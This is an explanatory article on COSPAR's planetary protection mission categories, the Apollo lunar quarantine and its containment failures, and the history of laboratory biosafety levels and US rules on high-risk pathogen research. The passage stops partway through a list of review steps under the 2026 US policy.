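# Planetary protection mission categories and restricted Earth return, compared with biosafety levels and AI safety levels

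## What planetary protection is and how a mission gets its category

Planetary protection is the set of rules meant to prevent two kinds of contamination by spacecraft. Forward contamination means carrying Earth organisms or organic material to another world, and backward contamination means bringing potentially harmful extraterrestrial material to the Earth or the Moon. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body founded in 1958, maintains the rules and sorts planetary missions into five categories. The category determines how much work a mission's builders have to do, from filing documents to sterilising hardware and sealing whatever the spacecraft brings back.

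COSPAR's current Policy on Planetary Protection (2026) gives two reasons for planetary protection: space missions must not compromise the scientific study of how life began and evolved, and the Earth needs protection from possible hazards in returned material.

The rules on forward contamination protect the search for life. A bacterium carried to Mars on a drill can end up in the drill's sample, and scientists may then mistake it for Martian life. Coustenis, Hedman and colleagues (2023), in *Planetary protection*, warn that Earth organisms could do irreparable harm to the search for life on other bodies. The rules on backward contamination are about safety. Nobody has found life beyond Earth, so the hazard is hypothetical, but Coustenis and colleagues defend the rules as prudent, in line with the precautionary principle in environmental protection. COSPAR treats the Earth and the Moon as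 a single environment for this purpose, so that people and cargo can keep moving freely between them.

Planetary protection policy is narrower than its name suggests. COSPAR explains on its Panel's web page that the policy does not protect other worlds for their own sake, or heritage sites on them. The policy does not cover asteroid deflection, and it places no constraints on missions in Earth orbit. It also does not cover pollution in general. *Toward “Safe” Chemicals and Materials on Mars* points out that the guidelines concentrate on microbes, although uncrewed missions have also left debris on the Martian surface for decades.

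### The treaty and COSPAR's standing

The legal basis for planetary protection is two articles of the Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967, entered into force that October and now has 118 parties.

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to explore the Moon and other celestial bodies in a way that avoids their "harmful contamination" and adverse changes to the Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter, and to adopt "appropriate measures" where necessary (United Nations, 2002). A state with reason to believe that its plans could harmfully interfere with other states' peaceful exploration must hold consultations before going ahead. A state concerned about another state's plans may request consultation, but Article IX gives it no veto.

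Article VI makes a state responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. The state must authorise a company's activities and keep supervising them. If a company wants to land on Mars, the government that authorises the landing must make sure that the landing complies with Article IX, because the government, not the company, is a party to the treaty.

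Neither article defines its terms. Coustenis and colleagues note that the treaty does not clearly define "harmful contamination". It also does not list sensitive worlds, set a standard of cleanliness, or mention COSPAR.

As a scientific adviser, COSPAR maintains the planetary protection policy to guide compliance with the treaty, and describes it as an "international voluntary and non-legally binding standard". Under the policy, everyone operating beyond Earth orbit "must implement controls" suited to the mission, but COSPAR cannot enforce this. Its Panel on Planetary Protection develops the policy but does not prescribe how to meet the requirements. The engineers who build the mission choose the methods, and the national or international authority responsible for the mission under the treaty certifies compliance. Roughly half of the Panel's appointed members represent such authorities, mostly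 space agencies, and the other half are independent scientists. The chair and vice-chairs may not represent an authority.

The policy binds a mission only when an agency or a state adopts it. According to *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025), the American, European and Japanese space agencies (NASA, ESA and JAXA) all use it as their baseline reference. NASA turns it into internal rules, including the procedural requirements in *NPR 8715.24*. This document provides for continuous monitoring of projects by the agency's safety staff, along with reviews and audits. It binds the public only through law or a contract, so a private company can come under it by working for NASA. The *NASA Planetary Protection Handbook* (Seasly, Benardini and colleagues, 2025) lists the document as effective from 24 September 2021 and expiring on 24 September 2026.

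*The COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection and the COSPAR Policy* (Hedman, Coustenis and colleagues, 2026) describes the guidelines as not legally binding but "globally supported". Most of these authors sit on the Panel, so they are partly describing their own success, but major agencies' adoption of the policy supports the claim. The lack of legal force would matter most for a mission from a country that has adopted no guidelines. Its government would still have to honour Article IX, but the treaty leaves its terms undefined.

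### From target and mission type to a category

Two facts about a mission fix its category: where it is going, and what it will do there.

COSPAR considers the target body's potential for indigenous life and how much the body could teach scientists about the origin of life and about chemical evolution, the chemistry that can lead from simple molecules towards living things. The mission type matters because a spacecraft that lands is more likely to spoil later research than one that flies past or orbits. The 2026 policy combines these two factors as follows.

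| Category | Missions it covers | Examples of targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Any mission to a body of no direct interest for chemical evolution or the origin of life | Mercury, Jupiter's moon Io |
| II | Any mission to a body of significant interest, with only a remote chance that contamination would compromise later research | Venus, the Moon, Jupiter |
| III | A flyby or orbiter at a body where that chance is significant | Mars, Jupiter's moon Europa |
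| IV | A probe or lander at a body where that chance is significant | Mars, Europa |
| V | Any mission that returns samples to the Earth or the Moon | The Moon (unrestricted), Mars (restricted) |

The chance is "remote" if Earth organisms could not survive and replicate anywhere on the body, or are very unlikely to reach a place where they could. It is "significant" if the body has such places, or places where contamination would spoil the chemical evidence, and contaminants have a plausible way of reaching them.

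The type of mission affects the category much more at some bodies than at others. At Venus, an orbiter and a lander are both Category II, but at Mars an orbiter is Category III and a lander is Category IV.

COSPAR assigns Category V to missions that bring material back to Earth, in addition to their outbound category. It has two subclasses. Unrestricted Earth return is for missions to bodies that scientific consensus deems to have no indigenous life, and its requirements apply only to the outbound flight. All other returns are restricted Earth returns, whose material must stay in containment until it has been sterilised or tested for life and biological hazard. A higher category number therefore does not always mean stricter requirements. For example, a mission that returns rocks from the Moon is Category V but faces lighter requirements than a Category III Mars orbiter.

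This arrangement is an example of tiered regulation. The regulator puts an activity in a class and then applies the requirements for that class, rather than working out safeguards for each activity from scratch. Much of the argument is then about which class an activity belongs in, because a team that knows its class can look up much of what it has to do. COSPAR does allow a mission to tailor its controls, as long as it still meets the protection objectives.

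An orbiter that maps Mars is Category III because of its destination and mission type. Its requirements include documentation, assembly in a cleanroom and a flight path that keeps the spent launch vehicle from hitting the planet. For a mission that lands on Mars, drills and sends rock back to Earth, the outbound leg is Category IV because it lands. The mission is also a Category V restricted return because scientists have no consensus that Mars is lifeless. Its team has to meet stricter cleaning requirements before launch and keep the rock contained all the way from Mars into a laboratory.

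The outbound and return parts of the sample return's classification are also linked, because the team cleans the outbound spacecraft partly to keep Earth microbes out of the returned rock. Such a microbe could be mistaken for Martian life, and COSPAR warns that this false positive could stop scientists from ever distributing the sample and lead to needlessly strict rules for later missions.

In April 2026, ESA published an estimate that planetary protection accounted for less than 1% of the cost of its Trace Gas Orbiter at Mars, and up to about 5% of the cost of the mission that is to land the Rosalind Franklin rover there (Blizovsky, 2026, *Toward Crewed Missions*, a Hebrew-language news article). These figures cover only the outbound part, since neither mission brings anything back. A sample return would also include the cost of containment.

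### Four questions about any tiered scheme

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes also use a tiered scheme, the biosafety levels, and some AI companies now tie their safeguards to how dangerous a model's capabilities are. These schemes are superficially similar to planetary protection categories, but the three differ in what they classify, who does the classifying, what happens when evidence is missing, and how a classification changes.

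COSPAR classifies missions, so Mars has no category of its own. A Mars mission's category depends on what the spacecraft will do there. Missions normally receive their category before launch, while engineers can still act on it.

The policy calls for "the best multidisciplinary scientific advice" and names no single decision-maker for assigning categories. In practice, a mission team can propose a category. The Panel reviews the proposal on request and may issue a category itself. If the Panel lacks the expertise for a case, COSPAR can set up a special committee, as it did for a Japanese mission to the moons of Mars.

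*Overview of Hayabusa2 extended mission's flyby of Near-Earth Asteroid (98943) Torifune* (2026) describes a simple case. The Japanese spacecraft Hayabusa2 had finished its main task at the asteroid Ryugu and was flying towards new targets when its team proposed Category I for a flyby of Torifune. The Panel approved the proposal on 12 May 2025. Nobody could have sterilised the spacecraft any further by then, so a stricter category would have been awkward for the team. JAXA, which operates Hayabusa2, also has a seat on the Panel, so the people who propose a classification and the people who approve it are not wholly separate groups. None of this suggests that Category I was wrong for a small asteroid.

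COSPAR usually leans towards caution when evidence is missing. A returning mission gets the unrestricted subclass only if scientific consensus deems the body lifeless, so doubt favours containment. Icy Worlds, which are nearly round bodies whose outermost layer is mostly water ice, start in Category III or IV, and a mission team that wants Category II has to justify it with an analysis. COSPAR is more lenient with asteroids and comets, and considers forward contamination controls unwarranted for most missions to them, except case by case. For samples from asteroids, comets and Icy Worlds, it asks six questions about conditions that would make a sample safe, such as whether the body never had liquid water. Containment is necessary only if the answer to all six is "no" or "uncertain", so a single well-supported "yes" avoids it.

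The Panel reviews peer-reviewed research and recommends policy amendments for COSPAR's Bureau to validate. The Panel endorsed the 2026 edition, which introduced the Icy Worlds rules, on 6 October 2025, and the Bureau approved it on 7 November. The new rules do not apply to missions already en route or in advanced stages of development.

COSPAR can change its tiered scheme by moving a mission to another category or by rewriting the requirements for a category. Cowing (2026), in *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*, reports that on 29 September 2026 the Panel endorsed a proposal that would change only the requirements, by giving Mars missions a second way to comply. Instead of following the existing prescriptive rules, a team could model how contamination might happen on its mission and show that the probability is low enough. The proposal then went to the Bureau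 for final approval.

Agencies can also rewrite their own requirements without waiting for COSPAR. *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman* (Cowing, 2026), published the same day, contains an order from NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, that moves the agency from detailed rules on microbe counts towards a probability limit for each mission. Missions that are actively searching for life keep their existing requirements. Isaacman asked for recommendations on the wider overhaul by December 2026 and told staff to engage with partners such as COSPAR "as appropriate, without presuming commitments or timelines".

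## One standard for every mission, and the Apollo quarantine (1958–1983)

Before COSPAR adopted mission categories in 1984, NASA and COSPAR tried to control forward contamination by setting a numerical limit on its probability. They had no such limit for backward contamination. NASA first faced that problem when the Apollo astronauts returned from the Moon, and it responded with quarantine.

In 1958, before any spacecraft had reached another world, the International Council of Scientific Unions, COSPAR's parent body, set up a committee on contamination by space exploration and adopted its code of conduct. According to Coustenis and colleagues, the American Ranger missions to the Moon in 1961 were the first to use the code.

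NASA's own first rule was too strict to follow. In October 1959 Abe Silverstein, its director of space flight programs, ordered staff to sterilise any payload that might hit a celestial body. Taken literally, this meant removing or killing every microbe. *When Biospheres Collide*, Meltzer's (2011) history of NASA's planetary protection work, describes how the agency quickly gave up on this, because treatment harsh enough to kill everything could also wreck the equipment, and even hospital sterilisation leaves some living material behind.

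### A limit on probability

Nobody could guarantee that a spacecraft carried no microbes, so NASA had to decide what chance of contamination to accept. L. D. Jaffe, an engineer on loan to NASA headquarters from its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimated that the best available methods could reduce the chance of a microbe surviving on a spacecraft to about 1 in 10,000. A NASA conference in July 1962 adopted this estimate of what was achievable as a goal for planetary flights.

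Jaffe wanted different limits for different destinations. Tests under simulated Martian conditions led him to think a microbe released on Mars was almost certain to grow. He gave a microbe about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding somewhere suitable on Venus, so he allowed a much higher chance (1 in 10) of releasing live organisms there. For the Moon, he thought cleaning the spacecraft would be enough.

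COSPAR's standard was more uniform. In May 1964 a study group from the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Belgium and the United Kingdom met in Florence, and each participant gave a best estimate for the quantities in the calculation. COSPAR's executive council adopted the group's recommendations in what Meltzer identifies as Resolution 26.5. The probability that a lander or atmospheric probe carried even one viable organism had to be below 1 in 10,000. The probability that an unsterilised flyby or orbiter would accidentally hit the planet could be no more than 3 in 100,000.

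The first limit applied to "any spacecraft intended for planetary landing or atmospheric penetration", so a probe entering Jupiter's atmosphere had to be as clean as a Mars lander. For Mars alone, COSPAR also called for "all practical steps" to prevent contamination until scientists had searched the planet for life, according to the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006). The United Nations committee on outer space included COSPAR's resolution of 20 May 1964 in its report that year, as Coustenis, Hedman and Doran (2024) note in *Briefing and updates from the COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection*.

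COSPAR intended these limits as an interim framework. In May 1966 one of its subcommittees recommended setting a limit for each planet instead of each spacecraft. The probability of contaminating a planet of biological interest during the period of biological exploration was to be no more than 1 in 1,000. NASA put this limit into a policy directive in September 1967, and COSPAR formally agreed to it in 1969, with each spacefaring nation getting a share of the allowed probability.

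To divide the limit, planners had to guess how much exploration there would be. In 1965 Carl Sagan and Sidney Coleman assumed 60 landers, 30 flybys and orbiters, and 1,200 biological experiments on Mars. COSPAR's 1969 decision used a fixed 20-year period, from 1968 to 1988.

The new limit also required planners to estimate the probability that Earth microbes would grow on the planet. The 1964 limit for landers had concerned only whether a living microbe was on board, but "contamination" in the 1969 limit meant that Earth microbes reached the planet and reproduced there.

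### The Apollo quarantine

None of these limits covered material coming back to Earth. In 1960 the Space Science Board, part of the US National Academy of Sciences, warned NASA about returned samples, and in 1962 it recommended quarantine for astronauts and samples. Carter (2001), in *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs*, a history based on NASA's records, finds that the agency took little notice. When engineers in Houston first proposed a room for handling moon rocks, in February 1964, they wanted 100 square feet of clean space to protect the rocks from contamination on Earth.

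That July, the Board brought NASA together with health, agriculture and army officials. They concluded that nobody could rule out life on the Moon, and recommended biological barriers around the samples and at least three weeks of strict quarantine for the astronauts. The clean room grew into the Lunar Receiving Laboratory, a building of more than 80,000 square feet. Congress appropriated $8.1 million for it in 1966.

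NASA also had to share some control. The Public Health Service had legal power to keep disease out of the country, and one of its senior officials warned that it would not let the astronauts back in unless NASA changed its recovery plans. In 1966 NASA and the regulators formed the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination, with members from the health, agriculture and interior departments, the National Academy of Sciences and NASA. The regulators insisted on removing the word "advisory" from its name.

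An agreement of August 1967 limited the regulatory agencies' powers. They could take action affecting the lunar programme only if the committee recommended it unanimously, which gave NASA a veto. NASA promised to consult the committee before doing anything that might compromise containment, except where the safe conduct of the mission required it.

Quarantine lasted 21 days from the crew's first exposure to lunar material. The astronauts travelled from the recovery ship to Houston in a sealed, converted Airstream trailer, then lived behind the laboratory's biological barrier. The crews of Apollo 11, 12 and 14 went through quarantine; Apollo 13 never landed on the Moon.

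Meanwhile, laboratory staff had about 30 days to decide whether the samples were safe. *Quarantine Testing and Biocharacterization of Lunar Materials*, by Taylor, Mieszkuc and colleagues, describes how NASA exposed as many kinds of organism as possible to a mixture of lunar dust and rock fragments and watched for infection. The tests covered 35 plant species and 15 animal species. Technicians injected the material into mice and quail, mixed it into insects' food, and put it into oysters through a hole drilled in the shell. They looked for viruses by adding extracts to eggs and to mammal, bird and fish cells. They also tried to grow microbes directly from the samples, in several culture media and at temperatures from 4 to 55 °C.

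The team found no lunar organisms. Many oysters died during the Apollo 11 and 14 tests, but the deaths occurred in all groups and the team could not connect them to lunar material. Some plants grew better with moon dust. Extracts of culture media that had been in contact with a mixture from two Apollo 11 core tubes were toxic to every microbe the team tried. The team could not reproduce the effect with other samples from the cores and never found its cause.

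### Where containment failed

The most serious gap came before the astronauts reached the laboratory. NASA originally planned to lift the closed capsule onto an aircraft carrier and open it inside a containment facility. According to a chronology in the National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002), that plan ended in October 1966, when NASA found that no American carrier had a deck crane rated to lift the capsule with its crew in high seas. The astronauts would have to open the hatch in the ocean. The capsule would also vent cabin air at 10,000 feet on the way down. When the committee objected to the venting in 1968, NASA considered a filter but rejected it because it would weigh 30 pounds.

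Wolf Vishniac, who represented the National Academy of Sciences on the committee, thought opening the capsule at sea made the rest of the quarantine pointless. In April 1969 the committee's chairman, David Sencer, protested to NASA's administrator that the plan violated the concept of containment, but he accepted it for the first landing if the crew followed strict cleaning procedures.

In its defence, NASA mainly cited the crew's safety. Its engineers pointed out that the astronaut Gus Grissom had nearly drowned when his Mercury capsule sank. Deke Slayton, the head of flight crew operations, argued that filtering the capsule's exhaust after splashdown would cause a dangerous build-up of carbon dioxide and make the cabin intolerably hot within 10 to 12 minutes.

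NASA also argued that the cabin would be clean by then. The astronauts would brush and vacuum up loose dust, and the air would pass repeatedly through lithium hydroxide filters during the three-day flight home. The committee waived the exhaust filters, and Slayton agreed that the astronauts would put on sealed garments with respirators before leaving the capsule. After the Apollo 11 splashdown, the crew found saltwater inside the garments, which suggests leaks. The National Research Council's chronology calls the vacuuming plans "ineffectual".

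An inspection of the laboratory in late 1968 found 140 deficiencies, and in a full-scale simulation in March 1969, every laboratory in the building broke containment at least once. John Hodge, who had led the inspection, suggested testing the building with the microbe that causes Q fever, an incapacitating but nonlethal disease. NASA's managers objected, and the committee advised against it. Nobody reinspected the building to check that NASA had made the changes the committee's inspectors asked for. Staff signed the last certificate of readiness less than 24 hours before Apollo 11 splashed down.

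*Where No Man Has Gone Before* (Compton, 1989), NASA's history of the lunar missions, records two accidents during the Apollo 11 quarantine that sent more people into isolation. On 1 August a glove ruptured in the vacuum system, exposing two technicians, and on 5 August a leaking autoclave (a steam steriliser) exposed four more people. During Apollo 12, a cut glove sent 11 people into quarantine, and others who had been exposed left before the guards arrived. The National Research Council concluded in 2002 that many other breaches went unreported. Many of the laboratory's scientists were sure that the Moon was sterile and knew that the quarantine had gaps at splashdown, so they saw little reason to put up with the rules.

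Even without accidents, staff would have broken quarantine for a medical emergency that the laboratory could not handle, because NASA's guidelines put human life first. A severe lunar infection could have been such an emergency.

The historian Dagomar Degroot searched the archives for a study in the journal *Isis*. Deccan Herald's *Cosmic luck* reports his finding that NASA officials knew lunar germs could pose an existential threat, though an improbable one. He concluded that the quarantine looked successful "only because it was not needed". IFLScience's *After returning from the Moon, the Apollo 11 crew quarantined* quotes Degroot as writing that tests had revealed critical problems with the autoclaves for almost a year, and that NASA ran out of time to fix them. He thinks any lunar microbes would probably have escaped.

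The National Research Council also judged the quarantine a failure, because any lethal microbes in the samples would have infected the Earth in both the Pacific Ocean and Houston. It was less critical of NASA's managers, who in its view mostly made the right decisions and had been told to put the mission and the crew first.

NASA could also argue that lunar life was unlikely. George Mueller, the head of its human spaceflight office, told Congress in March 1966 that the chance of bringing back deadly material was 1 in 100 million. Later that year he put the chance of contamination at 1 in a billion. Neither number was based on data, but most scientists did think lunar life very unlikely, and it was reasonable to weigh that against a real danger of drowning. This would have been a good argument for openly choosing a lighter quarantine. It is harder to reconcile with the deputy administrator's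 assurance to Congress in 1966 that NASA "must not take any risks".

### How the quarantine ended

NASA relaxed the rules as results came in. The Apollo 12 crew wore ordinary flight suits and respirators in place of the sealed garments. Early in 1970 the interagency committee reviewed the first two landings and, Compton writes, agreed to recommend ending crew quarantine because conditions on the Moon made it seem unnecessary. But the Space Science Board reviewed the policy that February and saw no reason to drop it. The Apollo 14 crew went into quarantine a year later.

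On 28 April 1971, NASA announced that the committee would no longer require quarantine for crews or samples. By then, the evidence that the Moon was lifeless was fairly strong. Its surface was hostile to life, and a wide range of tests had found no sign of life after three missions, each to a different landing site. However, these results did not show that the containment would have worked if there had been organisms to contain.

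### Viking and the case against a single standard

NASA made the largest effort to meet the limits on forward contamination with Viking, which sent two orbiters and two landers to Mars in the mid-1970s. The landers were to search for life, so microbes on board could have spoiled Viking's experiments as well as those of later missions.

Viking's builders first cleaned each lander to a bioburden of no more than 300,000 spores. NASA's standard test is to heat a sample to 80 °C, which leaves mainly hardy spores alive, and count the colonies that grow within 72 hours. The builders then baked the landers in dry heat to sterilise them. NASA credited this step with a 10,000-fold reduction, to the equivalent of 30 spores. Taken literally, 30 spores would still have far exceeded the 1964 limit, which allowed only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a single viable organism.

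Whether 30 spores met the later limit depended on a longer calculation. As the National Research Council explained in 2006, planners estimated the probability of contamination by multiplying six factors:

P(contamination) = N × R × P(survival) × P(impact) × P(release) × P(growth)

N is the number of organisms on the spacecraft before sterilisation, and R is the fraction remaining afterwards. The next three factors are the probabilities that an organism survives the journey, that the spacecraft hits the surface, and that the organism gets out of the spacecraft. The last is the probability that it then grows.

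Engineers could measure or model most of these factors, but there was little scientific basis for estimating the probability of growth. Estimates for Mars varied by as much as 10 orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978. After Viking, NASA asked the National Research Council for better estimates, and in 1978 a committee gave separate values for three regions of Mars.

The table shows how much depends on this factor in a simplified case where every organism survives, lands and gets out, and a single mission may use up the whole 1 in 1,000 limit.

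| Estimated probability of growth on Mars | Organisms a lander could carry | What a lander starting with 300,000 would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 (Jaffe, early 1960s) | 0.001 | Far more sterilisation than Viking had |
| 1 in 10 million (1978, polar caps) | 10,000 | A 30-fold reduction |
| 1 in 100 million (1978, below the surface elsewhere) | 100,000 | A threefold reduction |
| Less than 1 in 10 billion (1978, surface elsewhere) | More than 10 million | No sterilisation |

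A planner could justify almost any amount of sterilisation, including none, by choosing a different value for the probability of growth. The 1978 committee knew its values were subjective and wrote that it recommended a number "reluctantly", and only because COSPAR's policy required one. No Mars mission flew under its recommendations.

The bioburden figure was also uncertain, because counting microbes by growing them in a laboratory can miss up to 99% of those present.

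The single standard also applied to very different planets. The 1978 committee used the same 1 in 1,000 limit for Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune. Planners could account for the differences between these planets only by changing the factors in the calculation, especially the probability of growth, which they understood least. Even a team sending a spacecraft to a planet where Earth life had almost no chance of growing had to do the analysis and defend its numbers.

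NASA therefore looked for a simpler system that relied less on mathematical models, and in 1982 it proposed that COSPAR sort missions by target and type. The proposal still required a judgement about growth because, as the National Research Council pointed out, anyone who limits the chance of contamination and also prescribes a fixed amount of sterilisation implicitly assumes a value for the probability of growth.

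## Biosafety levels for laboratories (1969–2026)

In March 1984, the year COSPAR adopted its mission categories, the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) published a manual with four biosafety levels (BSLs) for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Each level is a set of laboratory practices, safety equipment and building features. Thousands of laboratory workers had caught the diseases they were studying, whereas the hazard in planetary protection is hypothetical.

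### From hazard classes to biosafety levels

Much of the early work took place at Fort Detrick, the US Army's biological research centre. Arnold Wedum directed health and safety there from 1944 to 1969, and UNC's *Biological Safety Manual* credits him with laying the foundation for evaluating the risks of infectious microbes.

In 1969 Wedum published a ranking of microbes by the danger they posed in a laboratory. ABSA International's *A History of the American Biological Safety Association* lists his four indicators: how many laboratory infections a microbe had caused, how small a dose could infect a person, whether infected animals passed it to their cagemates, and whether it appeared in the animals' urine or faeces. Human data on doses were scarce, so he assumed that the minimum infectious dose was about the same for people and animals. His tables covered 130 organisms or diseases.

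The CDC issued its own booklet that year, *Classification of Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard*, and revised it in 1974. The booklet sorted etiologic agents (things that cause disease) into classes of increasing hazard, so a laboratory could look up how dangerous experts thought a microbe was.

A list of known microbes was less useful once scientists could move genes between species, because the resulting organisms were not on it. NIH's 1976 guidelines for recombinant DNA research therefore tied safeguards to the type of experiment. They defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and combined them with "biological containment", the use of host microbes that survived poorly outside the laboratory.

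Richardson and Barkley (1984) modelled the four biosafety levels in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* on P1 to P4 and kept them consistent with the criteria for hazard classes 1 to 4. They wrote the manual because no single code of practice covered the range of work in American laboratories, although a 1979 review had concluded that the knowledge and equipment to prevent most laboratory infections already existed.

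### What each level adds

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. The table gives the main additions.

| Level | Agents it suits | Practices | Equipment | Building | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BSL-1 | Not known to cause disease in healthy adults | Hand washing, daily cleaning of work surfaces, no eating or pipetting by mouth | Laboratory coats | A sink and surfaces that are easy to clean | *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium |
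| BSL-2 | Moderate-risk agents already present in the community | Limited access, warning signs, precautions with needles | Safety cabinets for work that may cause splashes or airborne droplets | An autoclave available | Hepatitis B virus |
| BSL-3 | Can infect through the air and cause serious or lethal disease | Controlled access, decontamination of all waste | Cabinets for all open work with the agent | Two sets of doors, and air that flows inwards and does not recirculate | *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* |
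| BSL-4 | Dangerous and exotic, with a high risk of life-threatening disease | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit | Gastight cabinets, or full-body suits with their own air supply | A separate building or sealed zone, with treatment of exhaust air | Lassa fever virus |

The largest practical step is from BSL-2 to BSL-3. A hospital or university can run a BSL-2 laboratory in a conventional building, with much of the work on an open bench. BSL-3 requires special ventilation because the agents can infect people who breathe them in. BSL-4 adds barriers meant to contain the agent even if something goes wrong inside, so planners have used it as a starting point for containing samples from Mars.

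Richardson and Barkley call strict adherence to standard practices and techniques the most important element of containment, so the building matters less than the table may suggest. Lax discipline during the Apollo quarantine had already shown why adherence matters.

### Risk groups and risk assessment

Risk groups classify microbes by the disease they can cause, while biosafety levels describe the conditions for working with them. Risk Group 1 agents are not associated with disease in healthy adults. Risk Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Risk Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease for which treatment may exist, and Risk Group 4 agents cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually no treatment.

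Biosafety levels and risk groups often have matching numbers, which makes them easy to confuse. St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups* tells staff that the levels correlate with risk groups "but do not equate" to them. According to the trade magazine Lab Manager, a biosafety level is the conclusion of a risk assessment and depends on what someone is doing with an organism and on the volume and concentration involved.

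For example, the virus that causes Covid-19 stayed in the same risk group throughout the pandemic, but the World Health Organization notes that people did rapid tests outside laboratories, while scientists isolating the virus worked under heightened controls. In the United States, the CDC advised BSL-2 for routine diagnostic work and BSL-3 for growing the virus. A swab contains a limited amount of virus, and many tests inactivate it early. Growing the virus produces a large quantity of live, concentrated material, so a spill is much more dangerous.

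An assessment can also change the level because the microbe itself has changed. Under the 1984 manual, a laboratory should use the recommended level for a known agent unless specific information, such as data on virulence or antibiotic resistance, justifies a stricter or more lenient one. The laboratory director is primarily responsible for this judgement. For genetic engineering work, NIH also requires an institutional biosafety committee.

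Hospital laboratories often have to choose a level without knowing what is in a sample. Richardson and Barkley recommend starting at BSL-2, except in extraordinary cases such as a suspected haemorrhagic fever. COSPAR's default for returned samples is the reverse, but hospital laboratories have long experience with the microbes they are likely to meet, and nobody has comparable experience with Martian material.

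### Two disputes over placement

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Natural H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from person to person. Both teams used BSL-3 labs with extra safeguards, and other scientists asked whether the teams should have worked at BSL-4.

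Supporters of BSL-4 argued that the level for natural H5N1 should not determine the level for a strain that spreads between mammals. Few people had any immunity to H5 viruses, so a single infected worker could start a pandemic. Supporters of enhanced BSL-3 replied that flu, unlike most BSL-4 agents, has vaccines and antiviral drugs, and that enhanced BSL-3 already included filtered exhaust air and showers on exit. They also warned that requiring BSL-4 would exclude many flu researchers, because few BSL-4 laboratories existed.

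Canada required its highest containment level in 2012, while NIH chose BSL-3 with enhancements in 2013. The 1984 manual could have supported either choice. It reserves BSL-4 for agents with a "high individual risk of life-threatening disease", which fits a virus like Lassa better than a treatable flu, but it also describes maximum containment laboratories as suitable for agents that may cause serious epidemics. A single scale from 1 to 4 has to combine the danger to the worker with the danger to everyone else, and Canada and NIH weighted these dangers differently.

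The coronavirus dispute is more about missing evidence. Shi Zhengli, who led bat coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, said in 2020 that her laboratory did its coronavirus work at BSL-2 and BSL-3. The case for BSL-2 is that most bat coronaviruses are not known to have infected a person, and that requiring BSL-3 for all of them would make finding the few dangerous ones slower and more expensive. Critics answer that researchers cannot know beforehand whether a new relative of the SARS virus will infect human cells, and that some of the experiments are meant to find out.

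The critics have the better argument about live viruses closely related to SARS, because there is a specific reason to expect those to be dangerous. Their argument is weaker for the many samples that contain only genetic fragments or distantly related viruses. These conclusions don't depend on how the Covid-19 pandemic began.

### WHO's 2020 manual

The fourth edition of WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, published in 2020, replaced the biosafety levels with three sets of measures. Core requirements apply to every laboratory and include good microbiological practice, trained staff and waste decontamination. Heightened control measures are added for work assessed as higher risk. Maximum containment measures apply to the most dangerous work and correspond roughly to BSL-4.

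Earlier editions described both risk groups and biosafety levels, and many readers mistakenly concluded that a Risk Group 3 agent always needed a BSL-3 laboratory. A BSL-3 laboratory's ventilation is expensive to build and maintain, so a poorer country that believes every tuberculosis test requires one may end up doing fewer tests. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* presents the new approach as a way to balance safety measures with the actual risk "on a case-by-case basis" and give more people access to laboratory tests.

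Under the new approach, a laboratory assesses the agent, the procedure and the competence of its staff together, then picks measures to match. If the main danger is airborne droplets from one step, the laboratory might do that step in a safety cabinet instead of rebuilding the room. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* favourably describes this as a "novel approach" that lets each institution find a combination of measures that is effective and feasible with its resources.

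The main argument against the change is that flexible rules need good assessors. A laboratory with little money may also have little biosafety expertise, and it has an incentive to decide that the cheaper measures are enough. Fixed levels are also easier to inspect, because an inspector can check whether a room meets BSL-3 but has to redo some of the reasoning behind a custom set of measures to check whether it is adequate.

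The United States kept its four levels in the sixth edition of the CDC and NIH manual, also published in 2020. American rules rely on them for more than laboratory design. For example, under NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, the deadline for reporting some accidents depends on the laboratory's level.

NIH is reconsidering risk groups, which give little indication of how a microbe will behave after it has been genetically modified. In August 2026, it published a draft policy to replace its genetic engineering guidelines. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH asks whether risk groups are still a useful baseline compared with biosafety levels, particularly for genetically modified agents.

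### American rules on high-risk pathogen research

Biosafety levels govern how a laboratory does an experiment. After the H5N1 studies, American officials increasingly had to decide whether some experiments should be done.

The government's 2024 policy required review of research that someone could misuse to cause serious harm, and of research that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. COGR, an association of American research institutions, objected that the policy "vastly expands" the number of agents and experiments needing review and places heavy burdens on institutions.

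NIH (2025) planned to apply the policy from 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that called for replacing the policy and halting federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible. NIH then said it would end support for such projects in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, and suspend the rest, according to a University of Maine notice to its researchers. The Chinese news site Huxiu reported that about 40 projects were on hold by 2026, roughly half of them on tuberculosis.

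The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, or recreating an extinct agent.

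A proposal that might meet this definition goes through several steps:

1. The lead scientist judges whether the work could qualify and attests to the answer in writing.
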